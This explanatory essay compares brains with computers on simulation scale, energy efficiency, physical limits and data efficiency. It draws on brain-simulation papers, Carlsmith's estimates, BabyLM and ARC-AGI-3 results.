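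The largest network run in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) had 230 million neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses, and used 1,024 GPUs of Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer. The paper's figures for a network the size of the cerebral cortex, with 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, are a projection. Tangermann, in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*, misreports this work as a demonstration by a team at the Jülich Research Centre in Germany that such a network could run on the centre's JUPITER supercomputer, a claim that is often repeated.

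To estimate the requirements of larger networks, the researchers had each of four GPUs build its share of a network as if thousands of other GPUs were building the rest. No neurons fired in these tests, so the tests measured memory and set-up time but not how fast a simulation would run. The network was also wired at random.

Golosio and colleagues also ran a more realistic model of 32 visual areas of the macaque cortex, with 4.13 million neurons and 24.2 billion synapses. Each simulated second took about 15 seconds on 32 GPUs. They checked the model's spiking patterns against those from an earlier version of their software. This is a sensible way to find programming errors, but it can't show whether the model resembles a real macaque cortex.

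In September 2026, Feng and colleagues reported CerebroSim, a simulation with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. These figures match the usual count of neurons in the human brain and the lower of the two usual estimates of synapses. The simulation ran on 18,432 nodes, or separate computers, of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. They did not report its speed relative to real time.

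| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Type of neuron | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Brain, rat cortex, 2015 | 31,000 | 37 million | many compartments | IBM Blue Gene |
| Fudan, human brain, 2024 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | point | 14,012 GPUs |
| Fugaku, mouse cortex, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | many compartments | 145,728 nodes |
| Leonardo, random network, 2025 | 230 million | 2.59 trillion | point | 1,024 GPUs |
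| JUPITER, random network | 20 billion | 100 trillion | point | projection only |
| CerebroSim, human brain, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | point | 18,432 nodes |

### Why memory and links are the bottleneck

The LineShine nodes that ran CerebroSim can together perform about 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, more than Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for level 4. The simulation used 24.44 × 10^15 FLOP/s, or 1.1% of the nodes' capacity. The processors spent most of their time on something other than arithmetic. Zanichelli and colleagues find the same pattern in simulations of mammal brains more generally, and identify memory and the links between processors as the main hardware limits, ahead of processing power.

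Suppose a simulator stores each synapse in 16 bytes, with 8 for the number of the receiving neuron, 4 for the strength and 4 for the delay before a spike arrives. Then 10^14 synapses take up

10^14 × 16 bytes = 1.6 × 10^15 bytes = 1.6 petabytes

A GPU with 64 gigabytes of memory could hold 4 billion of these synapses, so the whole set would fill 25,000 GPUs. Real simulators may need more memory per synapse. In the largest run by Golosio and colleagues, each 64-gigabyte GPU held 2.53 billion synapses, or about 25 bytes per synapse. At that rate, 10^14 synapses would take 2.5 petabytes and nearly 40,000 GPUs.

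A disk could hold this much data cheaply, but it is too slow. Whenever a neuron fires, the program has to find its thousands of synapses, read each one, and add its strength to the input of the receiving neuron. That is only about one addition for every 16 bytes read. A LineShine node can read about 8 terabytes per second from its fastest memory and perform 120.6 trillion operations per second, so it could do about 240 operations in the time it takes to read one synapse. Faster arithmetic would hardly help, because the processor would spend more time waiting for data.

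The wait is longer because neurons fire at unpredictable moments and their targets are scattered across memory. The fastest memory on LineShine's 18,432 nodes also totals only about 1.2 petabytes, less than the 1.6 petabytes in the example, and the rest of their memory is slower.

Spikes also have to travel between nodes. Feng and colleagues found that each part of their program had to send spikes to about 19,000 others on average, in messages of 357 bytes. Links work best with messages of several thousand bytes, and the team estimated that 357-byte messages would use about 4.4% of a link's capacity.

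In real brains, spikes take time to travel along an axon, so a simulated message about a spike doesn't have to arrive at once. CerebroSim uses this delay to bundle spikes that are going the same way and send many of them early, while the processors are still busy with other calculations. This improved overall performance by between 59% and 262% compared with standard methods.

Feng and colleagues' simulator can save memory by not storing synapses. It draws them at random from a set of probabilities, using a procedure that always gives the same result from the same starting number. Whenever a neuron fires, the simulator can regenerate the same synapses, use them, and discard them. In a test on a small part of the brain, this method and a more compact index together cut memory use to 21.8% of the original.

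### The size of a brain

Regenerating synapses in this way works only because they are generated from a few probabilities and a random number, and contain no information about anyone's brain. A real person's synapses depend on genes and a lifetime of experience, so a program that copied that person would have to store them. A simulation whose synapses changed as it learned would also have to store them. CerebroSim's synapses never change, because Feng and colleagues think the evidence about plasticity is too weak to model it across a whole brain.

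Thomas Nowotny, who works on brain simulation at the University of Sussex, told New Scientist, as Tangermann reports, that even with simulations of a brain's size, "we can't make simulations of the brain". A faster computer can provide the right number of neurons and synapses, but simulating a brain also requires the right connections between neurons, with the right strengths, and neurons that respond as the real ones do. Only measurements can provide those details.

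The human-scale simulations meet three of the five minimum conditions that Zanichelli and colleagues set for an emulation. They cover all the neurons, use point neurons, and run at the timescale of spikes. They don't meet the other two because they lack a synapse-level connectome, which doesn't exist for the human brain, and represent few of the brain's cell types.

The tests of these models are also weak. Feng and colleagues show that their network fires more irregularly when they set it up to imitate epilepsy, but they acknowledge that its activity doesn't appear to match brain scans. The Fudan model did resemble brain scans, but the researchers had adjusted it to do so. The usual scans measure slow changes in blood flow, averaged over large groups of neurons. In CerebroSim, one voxel of cortex contains about 870,000 neurons, and a huge number of firing patterns could produce the same average.

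As for processing, the second half of C3, a computer can already run a point-neuron model of human size, though not necessarily in real time. If a faithful copy needs level 5, it would take thousands of times more computing than today's largest machines offer, and level 6 would take a thousand times more than that. At any of these levels, researchers would still lack the data to make the model a copy.

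### Predicting scans instead of spikes

Stanford's Digital Brain Project, announced in 2026, tries to predict the brain's activity from brain scans without simulating neurons. Such a program doesn't need to store 10^14 synapses or send billions of spikes between processors, and it can learn directly from data that hospitals and laboratories can collect.

A program built to predict brain scans may do so better than a human-scale spiking network. But by Zanichelli and colleagues' definitions, it would be a simulation rather than an emulation even if its predictions were perfect, because nothing inside it corresponds to the cells that produce the activity. For example, a researcher studying how the loss of one type of neuron would affect a patient's brain could not remove those neurons from the program, because it has none.

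## How energy-efficient is the brain compared with computers?

A brain runs on about 20 watts, while a single AI chip can draw 700 watts or more. These figures don't show which is more efficient, because efficiency is the work done per unit of energy, and nobody knows how to measure the brain's work in a computer's units. In *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*, Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026) think the brain's exact efficiency may stay unknown until someone defines a biological counterpart to the FLOP. On current estimates, the brain could be anywhere from a few times less efficient than a modern chip to thousands of times more efficient.

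### Where the 20 watts go

The brain uses much of its energy to pump back the charged atoms that cross cell membranes, both when neurons spike and when they are silent. Attwell and Laughlin (2001) produced an influential energy budget for rodent grey matter, the tissue that contains most of the brain's synapses. They concluded that spikes and the currents they cause at synapses use most of the energy used for signalling.

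Carlsmith cites Peter Lennie's later energy budget for the neocortex, the largest part of the cortex. Lennie estimates that keeping resting neurons ready to fire takes 28% of the energy, spiking 13%, restoring the balance of charged atoms after spikes another 13%, and keeping glia at their resting voltage 10%. Other work that Carlsmith cites attributes about 40% of the whole brain's energy to housekeeping, such as making proteins and fats, but these estimates are loose.

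Levy and Calvert (2021) divided the energy differently. They counted sending spikes and releasing transmitter as communication, and combining a neuron's inputs as computation. They found that communication in human cortex uses 35 times as much energy as computation. *Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1* cites this result to argue that spikes must carry enough information to justify the energy they use. The ratio depends on which processes count as communication, since a spike is also the result of a neuron's computation.

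### How the brain saves energy

Neurons save energy by firing rarely. Lennie estimates that one cortical spike uses 2.4 billion molecules of ATP, the cell's fuel, or about 2.6 × 10^-10 joules. If all 16 billion neurons in the cortex fired once per second, they would use about 4 watts. At ten spikes per second, they would use 40 watts, twice what the whole brain uses.

AI chips usually do the arithmetic for every connection in a network, even when one of the numbers is zero. Carlsmith quotes an estimate by Cerebras, a chipmaker, that 50 to 98% of the multiplications on such chips are wasted. Chiel and colleagues say these chips' energy use grows with the square of the number of simulated neurons, while a brain's grows in proportion to its number of neurons.

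Short connections also save energy, because a longer axon has more membrane to restore after each spike. Most of the brain's connections are local, but the long ones become more of a burden in larger brains. *Beyond scaling* explains that the wiring needed for communication grows faster than the brain itself. Many large language models have a similar problem because they compare every word in a text with every other word, so the number of comparisons grows faster than the text.

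The brain also stores information where it uses it. A synapse both holds its strength and applies it, whereas a computer usually has to fetch numbers from a separate memory. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* puts the energy needed to add two 32-bit numbers at about 20 femtojoules (2 × 10^-14 joules) and the energy needed to fetch them from memory at about 1.3 nanojoules, roughly 64,000 times as much.

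Jacob Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* (2022), a long online essay, estimates what this would mean for a network the size of a brain. Suppose a GPU had to read 10^15 bits of connection strengths from memory 3 centimetres away, at 10^-19 joules per bit per nanometre:

10^15 × 10^-19 × 3 × 10^7 = 3,000 joules

Doing this 100 times per second would take 300 kilowatts. A brain sends only the neurons' outputs over such distances, and it has about 10,000 times fewer neurons than connections. Data centres can reduce the energy used per request by fetching each number once and using it for many requests.

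### Chips that imitate the brain

Neuromorphic chips copy some of these features. Chiel and colleagues describe Intel's Loihi 2, whose circuits act as spiking neurons and send messages only when a neuron fires. In 2024 Intel combined 1,152 of these chips in a system called Hala Point, which can hold 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses and draws up to 2,600 watts. Holding 10^14 synapses would take about 780 such systems and 2 megawatts, which is 100,000 times the brain's power. Intel says Hala Point can run its neurons 20 times faster than a brain, so for the same amount of activity the systems would use closer to 5,000 times as much energy as the brain.

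IBM's NorthPole chip places all its memory beside its processors, though it doesn't use spikes. Modha and colleagues (2023), who designed it, reported that it classified 25 times as many images per joule as a GPU made with comparable manufacturing technology. The chip's memory is small, however, so running a large language model takes many of them. Putting memory next to processing saves energy on some tasks, but neither chip comes close to running a brain-sized network on 20 watts.

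### The least energy needed to erase a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer identified a physical minimum for the energy needed to erase information. Suppose a memory cell is equally likely to hold a 0 or a 1, and a computer resets it to 0 whichever it holds. The reset reduces the cell's possible states from two to one. Its entropy, which is Boltzmann's constant k times the natural logarithm of the number of possible states, therefore falls by k ln 2.

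Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much as the cell loses. Adding heat Q to surroundings at absolute temperature T raises their entropy by Q/T, so

Q / T ≥ k ln 2, which means Q ≥ kT ln 2

The brain's temperature is about 310 kelvin, which gives

1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit

20 / (3 × 10^-21) ≈ 7 × 10^21 bits per second

A brain running on 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second, even if it uses all its energy for this.

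### From erased bits to FLOP/s

Carlsmith uses this limit to estimate the maximum computing power needed to match a brain. An ordinary FLOP takes two numbers and returns one, so if the numbers have 8 bits each, it erases at least 8 bits. A perfect computer with the brain's power consumption and temperature could do at most about 9 × 10^20 FLOP/s. Practical designs for multiplying two 8-bit numbers erase about 512 bits, which lowers the maximum to about 10^19 FLOP/s.

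These limits apply to a computer that does ordinary FLOPs, and the brain may work differently. Carlsmith compares the problem to estimating how many bricks a new bridge needs from the amount of mortar in an old one, which fails if the old bridge is made of steel.

In principle, a computation doesn't have to erase any information. If a machine adds two numbers and keeps one of them along with the sum, it loses nothing, because subtraction recovers the other number. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank* (2020) explains that reversible computing combines such operations with hardware that gives off almost no heat. If brains worked like this, they could do more computation than we would estimate from the number of bits they erase.

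There is little sign that brains compute near Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. Lennie's estimate implies that a cortical spike uses nearly 10^11 times this minimum. *Brain activity and cognition* cites measurements in blowflies, whose visual systems use about 5 × 10^-14 joules per bit, or 17 million times the minimum. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), the physicist Jess Riedel says the brain's computation is very unlikely to be anywhere near the limit.

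Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, told Carlsmith that the brain would need at least 10 ATP molecules to do as much useful computation as one FLOP. The brain uses at most about 2 × 10^20 of these molecules per second, so he estimates that its computation is equivalent to less than 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. This argument relies more on a judgement about biology than on Landauer's limit, but it doesn't assume that the brain does ordinary FLOPs. Carlsmith finds such arguments persuasive but not conclusive, and thinks there is less than a 10% chance that matching the brain takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s.

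### How large is the efficiency gap?

Carlsmith considers anything from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s a plausible estimate of the computing that would match the brain's abilities. Dividing an estimate by 20 watts gives an efficiency to compare with a chip's. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip released in 2022, draws up to 700 watts and performs about 10^15 FLOP/s. If the brain is also worth 10^15 FLOP/s, it is

(10^15 / 20) / (10^15 / 700) = 35

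times as efficient as the chip. Nvidia's newer B200 draws about 1,000 watts and performs about 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s, while the older V100 draws 300 watts and performs about 10^14. The table shows how many times as efficient as each chip the brain would be.

| Computing that matches the brain | V100 (2017) | H100 (2022) | B200 (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 FLOP/s | 1.5 | 0.35 | 0.2 |
| 10^15 FLOP/s | 150 | 35 | 22 |
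| 10^17 FLOP/s | 15,000 | 3,500 | 2,200 |

At the lowest estimate of the computing needed to match a brain, both newer chips are more efficient than the brain. A lower estimate makes the brain less efficient by this measure. The choice of estimate changes the brain's calculated efficiency by a factor of 10,000, while chip efficiency improved about sevenfold between the V100 and the B200.

The table lists the chips' maximum speeds, which real programs rarely reach, and its power figures leave out cooling and the rest of the computer, so the real gap is somewhat larger than the table suggests. But the speeds are for 16-bit numbers, and the B200 is about four times as fast with 4-bit numbers, which are precise enough for some AI work.

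### Is the brain close to the physical limits?

Cannell argues that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the physical limits for a device of its size. If so, ordinary computers could never become vastly more efficient than brains. He says a switch operating at Landauer's minimum energy would be right only half the time, so a reliable bit takes about 1 electronvolt (1.6 × 10^-19 joules), roughly 50 times the minimum.

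He then treats a wire or an axon as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, each of which uses that much energy to pass on a bit. Using his estimate of the total length of the brain's wiring and a rate of 10 bits per second, he gets about 1 watt. For synapses, he assumes that the more precise ones do the equivalent of an 8-bit multiplication, which takes about 100,000 charged particles at 0.1 electronvolts each. This comes to 0.16 watts at 10^14 operations per second and 1.6 watts at 10^15. His minimum for the whole brain is therefore one to three watts, compared with the 10 watts he assumes it uses.

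The tile model drew the strongest objections. Landauer's limit applies to erasing a bit, and moving a bit doesn't erase it. The energy a metal wire loses depends on properties such as its resistance and voltage, which engineers can change. Cannell's figure is close to the losses in wires on today's chips, but it isn't a physical limit. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023) credits one critic with a worked example of a coaxial cable that would lose less energy than Cannell's minimum.

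Critics also disputed how much energy a computer must use to be reliable. A device may need 1 electronvolt to hold a bit securely, but in principle it can recover most of that energy when it erases the bit. Cannell replies that his limits are for conventional computers, which don't recover it, and his essay does say this. But his limits then depend on what engineers can build, which makes them much less certain than limits set by thermodynamics.

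The contest's organiser, who judged the entries as a layman, had been sympathetic enough to Cannell's view to give a talk on it. After more than 100 comments, he became much more sceptical and thought the tile model was probably invalid. This doesn't settle the physics, but the objections to the model are strong. Cannell may still be right that a conventional computer of the brain's size and speed couldn't be much more efficient. If so, his argument would limit how far machines can surpass the brain's efficiency, but machines could still match the brain's abilities by using more power.

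### Training, use and energy per task

Training an AI system takes energy once, and running it takes energy each time someone uses it. Carlsmith gives the example of a network that needs about 10^10 FLOPs to classify an image but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times more.

Training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took over 1,000 megawatt-hours, according to *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*. A 20-watt brain uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in its first 20 years, so training GPT-3 took as much energy as nearly 300 brains use in that time. Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026) likewise say in *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI* that brains use orders of magnitude less energy for a lifetime of learning than AI systems do.

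Much larger training runs are now possible. In September 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation, ranked Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data centre, at about 946 megawatts, which is as much power as 47 million brains use. If training one model took the whole data centre 100 days, it would use about 2.3 million megawatt-hours, the same energy as 650,000 brains use over 20 years. But developers can copy a trained model, while every person has to learn from the beginning. If copies of the model did the work of more than 650,000 people, the training energy per worker replaced would be less than one brain uses in 20 years.

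The brain's energy efficiency in use, compared with a computer's, depends heavily on the task. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers in one's head takes at least a minute, during which the brain uses 1,200 joules. A chip needs a few billionths of a joule, mostly to fetch the numbers.

Recognising objects is a fairer test, because brains evolved to do it. Carlsmith describes a network that needs about 10^9 FLOPs per image and does roughly as well as people on a standard test. An H100 at full speed would use 0.7 millijoules per image. People can recognise about ten images per second, and the brain uses 2 joules in a tenth of a second. If only 1% of that energy goes into recognising the image, the brain uses 20 millijoules, about 30 times as much as the chip. However, networks that cope better with unfamiliar photographs need about 100 times more computing, so the chip would use 70 millijoules per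 image and the brain would be more efficient.

Energy use is harder to compare for writing. Google reported in August 2025 that a typical text request to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, including cooling and idle machines. A brain uses that much in 43 seconds, and most people would need longer to write a few good paragraphs. But the figure leaves out training, and some of Gemini's answers are wrong or trivial. A program that works on a problem for hours also uses far more energy than a single request. None of these comparisons covers the full range of work that AGI would have to do, but they show that machines can already do some useful tasks with no more energy than a brain would use.

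### Does energy block machine intelligence?

Stiefel and Coggan calculate the power that a superintelligent machine would need as

E = E_brain × f × G × s

E_brain is the power of one brain, and f is how many times more efficient a brain is than a computer. G is the number of people whose combined intelligence the machine has to match, and s is how far it has to surpass them. Their answer is so large mainly because they use f = 2.7 × 10^13, which they derived from the Blue Brain simulation.

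With the H100 and Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s, f is 35. For a machine three times as capable as one person, the same equation then gives

20 × 35 × 1 × 3 = 2,100 watts

Three H100 chips draw this much power. If matching the brain takes 10^17 FLOP/s, the hardware would need 210 kilowatts, which is still a tiny fraction of what Colossus 2 draws.

Stiefel and Coggan insist that any machine must do as much computation as the brain, but the amount their simulation implies conflicts with the brain's own energy budget. The simulation needed a computer capable of about 1.46 × 10^15 FLOP/s for 10 million neurons and ran 30,000 times slower than real time. Scaled up to their figure of 10^11 neurons in real time, this is

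1.46 × 10^15 × 10^4 × 3 × 10^4 ≈ 4 × 10^23 FLOP/s

That is about 60 times the number of bits a brain can erase per second. Even if the processors were idle 98% of the time, they would still slightly exceed the limit. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), the physicist calls Landauer's limit a strong concern for anyone who thinks replicating the brain's computation takes much more than 10^22 FLOP/s. Unless the brain's operations are almost perfectly reversible, the simulation does far more arithmetic than the brain needs.

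Memory may add more than arithmetic to the energy needed to run a brain-sized network. Cannell estimates that a GPU from 2021 had enough processing power for such a network but less than a thousandth of the memory it would need. Running one copy would take about 1,000 GPUs, which would draw around 300 kilowatts at 300 watts each. The same GPUs could run about 1,000 copies at once, but moving the data would make each copy use much more energy than a brain.

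Electricity for a machine that used 1,000 times the brain's power would cost only $2 per hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A commenter on *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* therefore thought the dispute about wires mattered little.

Energy could still limit how many such machines people can run. Running one 700-watt machine for every person on Earth would take 5.6 terawatts, nearly five times the US generating capacity that Stiefel and Coggan cite.

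## How much data does the brain need to learn?

According to premises E1 and E2, brains are also more data-efficient than machines, meaning that they need less experience to reach a given level of skill. If experience is counted in words, the brain's advantage is very large. But a child learns from much more than words, and starts life with a brain that evolution has already shaped.

### Words heard and words read

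Children hear roughly 2 to 7 million words a year, so 100 million is a generous estimate of what someone has heard by age 13. That is about 21,000 words a day.

Language models read far more. Developers measure their text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) says the company trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion of them. In English a token is about three quarters of a word, so

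36 × 10^12 × 0.75 = 2.7 × 10^13 words

2.7 × 10^13 / 10^8 = 270,000

Qwen3 was therefore trained on about 270,000 times as many words as a 13-year-old has heard. Training on this scale, with trillions of words, is typical for current models, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026).

This doesn't mean a machine needs 270,000 times as much text to learn what a teenager knows. Qwen3's training text covered 119 languages and a lot of science and computer code, and few teenagers know much of that. Developers also had little reason to use less text while it was cheap and adding more kept improving their models. A fairer test would give a model only as many words as a child hears.

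### Training on a child's share of words

Researchers have run such a test, the BabyLM Challenge, every year since 2023. Teams train language models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track, and compete on the same tests. Many of the tests use pairs of sentences, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". The model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

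The organisers received more than 30 entries in the first round. The winners used an improved version of an older type of model that learns by filling in missing words, and they outscored some models trained on trillions of words. Many teams tried to imitate childhood by training on easy text before harder text, but this mostly didn't help. In 2024, the best entry combined filling in missing words with predicting the next one. The organisers also found that entries trained with more computation tended to do better, and that no entry beat the organisers' baseline models in a track that combined text with images.

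The later rounds have made the conditions more like a child's. Some early entries were trained on the same text hundreds of times, so the 2025 rules limited training to ten passes through the data. That round also introduced a track in which a small model learns by interacting with a larger one. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese to the fourth round.

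BabyLM's results are good evidence that a machine can learn much of a language's grammar from about as many words as a child hears. They provide much less evidence about general knowledge or reasoning, where small models remain weak. The training text also differed from what children hear. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) reports that only 39% of the first round's text was "developmentally plausible", meaning the kind of language children encounter, and the rest included sources such as Wikipedia.

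Other researchers have looked for ways to learn more from a fixed amount of text when computing power is plentiful. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues trained a model many times over on the same 200 million tokens, or about 150 million words. To discourage memorising, they penalised large connection strengths much more heavily than usual. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. They estimate that the combined method can match a standard one with about a fifth of the data, and they expect the saving to persist with more text.

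A fivefold saving in data is tiny compared with a factor of 270,000. But it came from fairly simple changes, and it shows that developers can, to some extent, use more computing to make up for having less data.

### What else a child takes in

Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, objects that counting words ignores most of a child's experience. In his talks he estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and that the optic nerves have 2 million fibres, each carrying about one byte per second:

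16,000 × 3,600 × 2 × 10^6 ≈ 1.2 × 10^14 bytes

An earlier version of LeCun's estimate assumed ten bytes per second and gave a total ten times larger. At about 4 bytes per token, Qwen3's training text comes to 1.4 × 10^14 bytes. So by his measure a small child has received about as much data as a large language model. LeCun uses this comparison to argue that machines will have to learn from video as well as text to become as intelligent as people.

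But much of this data may be of little use. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that people act on information at only about 10 bits per second. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that this rate measures how quickly a person determines which of a task's possible outcomes occurs. A fast typist makes about 10 keystrokes per second, and each character of English carries about 1 bit because the earlier letters make the next one easy to guess, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits per second. Pressing a key slightly harder adds no information, since the text stays the same. Zheng and Meister found similar rates across tasks as different as perception and memory.

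LeCun's estimate implies 16 million bits per second, which is 1.6 million times Zheng and Meister's figure of 10 bits per second. The two figures can both be right because LeCun counts all the data that enters through the eyes, while Zheng and Meister count only the information that makes a difference to a task. When a child recognises her grandmother, her eyes have sent millions of bits to her brain, but it takes only a few bits to specify which person she is seeing.

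Neither figure measures how much data a brain learns from. A child can learn what faces and falling objects look like without acting on what they see at the time, so 10 bits per second is too low as a limit on learning. LeCun's figure is probably too high, because what a child sees at one moment is usually almost identical to what they see the next.

The result of the comparison depends largely on the measure used. The last row assumes 14 waking hours a day and 1 bit per character for Qwen3's text.

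| Measure | Child | Qwen3 | Qwen3 / child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 10^8 by age 13 | 2.7 × 10^13 | 270,000 |
| Raw data | 1.2 × 10^14 bytes by age 4 | 1.4 × 10^14 bytes | about 1 |
| Information at the rate people act on it | 2.4 × 10^9 bits by age 13 | 1.4 × 10^14 bits | 60,000 |

LeCun's objection is fairly weak for language. Nearly all of the data in his estimate comes through the eyes, yet children who are blind from birth learn to speak fluently. His objection is stronger for skills such as clearing a table or driving, which depend on knowing how objects move. A system trained only on text has to learn this from written descriptions.

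### Does evolution count as earlier training?

A newborn brain is the result of hundreds of millions of years of natural selection. If that counts as training, the brain has had far more of it than any machine, and some AI forecasters base estimates on the amount of computation in evolution. But evolution could pass on only what fits in the genome.

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, each of which can take four forms and so holds 2 bits. That makes 6 billion bits, or roughly 0.8 gigabytes. Even the shorter list of a human brain's connections, at 0.5 petabytes, is more than 600,000 times as large. A worm's genome, at about 25 megabytes, is large enough to hold such a list for the worm. Its 5,000 synapses would take about 11 kilobytes to list, at 18 bits to name the two neurons at each one.

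Most of the detail in a human brain's wiring must therefore come from somewhere else. Some comes from growth rules, and the rest comes from learning and chance. A growth rule can, for example, make one type of cell grow towards a chemical that another type releases, and one rule can place millions of connections.

Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, calls this compression of the wiring the "genomic bottleneck". He argues that most of what animals do is encoded in the genome, not learned. A foal can walk within hours of birth, too soon to have learned by trial and error. When animals do learn, Zador thinks they learn quickly because they are born with highly structured brains. If he is right, comparing a child with an untrained network is misleading, because the child starts with useful brain structure that the network lacks.

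Zador and three colleagues at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York later tested the idea on artificial networks. Their algorithm uses a small network as the "genome" of a larger one. The small network takes the labels of two neurons and returns the strength of the connection between them, so it can generate all the large network's connections without storing them. The researchers shrank several networks by orders of magnitude this way, and the regenerated networks could do nearly as well as fully trained ones before any training of their own. On harder problems, they also adapted better to new tasks.

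This supports the claim that a short description can contain a lot of inborn ability, at least for the fairly simple tasks tested. Zador goes further and suggests that animals learn well because the genome's limited space forces it to encode general rules. One reason to doubt this is that much of the human genome seems to do nothing, so evolution doesn't appear to have run out of space. But mutations limit how much useful DNA natural selection can maintain, and that limit could be tight even in a genome with unused space.

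Evolution is therefore a poor analogy for training a language model. The largest Qwen3 model has 235 billion adjustable numbers, which take up 470 gigabytes at two bytes each, nearly 600 times the size of the genome. A genome is too small to pass on that much detailed knowledge, but it can pass on a good starting layout and good rules for learning. This is closer to what engineers provide when they design a network and choose how to train it. Evolution probably explains part of the brain's data efficiency, though nobody knows how much.

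### Kurzweil and Myers on the size of the genome

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for his predictions about AI, used the size of the genome to argue that the brain's design is fairly simple. According to a press report quoted on Slashdot (2010), he estimated that removing repetition from the genome's 800 million bytes and compressing the rest would leave 50 million. He said about half of that concerns the brain, which makes 25 million bytes, or a million lines of code.

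Compression alone wouldn't shrink the genome that much, because even specialised programs reduce its size by only about a fifth. But by one estimate natural selection preserves only about 8% of human DNA, and 8% of 750 million bytes is 60 million. Kurzweil's figure is reasonable if it refers only to that part of the genome.

PZ Myers, a developmental biologist, thought it was completely wrong to assume that the genome contains the brain's design. In a post reprinted in Gizmodo's *Ray Kurzweil does not understand the brain*, he wrote that the genome contains molecular tools and the conditions for using them, and the brain takes shape as cells interact with each other and their surroundings. Biologists understand only a tiny fraction of those interactions.

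Kurzweil answered that he had never proposed working out the brain from the genome, and had only wanted to rebut the claim that a comparable system would take trillions of lines of code. Myers replied in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* (2010) that the genome is a seed, and that the processes it starts keep adding information. *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) points out that by then both men agreed nobody could reverse-engineer a brain from its genome. They still disagreed about whether a small genome means a simple brain.

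Myers makes the stronger argument about copying a brain. The 25-million-byte program runs on living cells, so to run it on a computer, researchers would have to simulate how proteins fold and how cells move and signal. The result would be a newborn's brain without anyone's memories.

Kurzweil's argument is stronger for machines that only have to match the brain's abilities. Much of the information that development adds comes from chance, which a machine doesn't need, or from experience, which a machine can get by training. The information that evolution contributed may then be small enough for people to write down. But a short program can still be very hard to find, just as a 32-byte encryption key is hard to guess even for someone who knows its length.

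### Learning unfamiliar games

Comparing total training data doesn't show how quickly a trained system learns something new. In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and created a set of puzzles to measure it. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, describes a more demanding version in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

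ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares. The player can press a few keys or click on a square, but gets no instructions and has to discover the aim. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, so that players need only basic ideas, such as that objects persist and can collide. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. Their claim that people can solve 100% of the games means that every game passed this test.

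The score depends on how many actions the system takes compared with people. If h is the number of actions in a fairly good human attempt and a is the system's number, a completed level earns

(h / a)²

up to a limit for systems that beat people. A system that takes 20 actions where the person took 10 earns 25%, and one that takes 100 earns 1%. Later levels count for more, and unfinished levels earn nothing. The score is therefore not the share of games that the system solves. OpenAI estimates in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

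In March 2026, the best general-purpose AI model scored 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a July score of 30.16% for the Anthropic model of that name. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with another.

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. The standard harness is simple and the same for every model, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI had already complained that this harness discarded its models' private reasoning after every action, so they had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead, the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games.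 The foundation's second harness, the Provider Adapter, gives Astra the same two features. With it, Astra scored 96.7% even with extended reasoning turned off.

The 62.7% is the right figure for comparing models with each other. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises the widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, because Sol's score came from the standard harness. The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing a machine with a person, since the human testers could remember what they had been thinking. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected that AI systems, even when they solved a game, would need many more actions than people.

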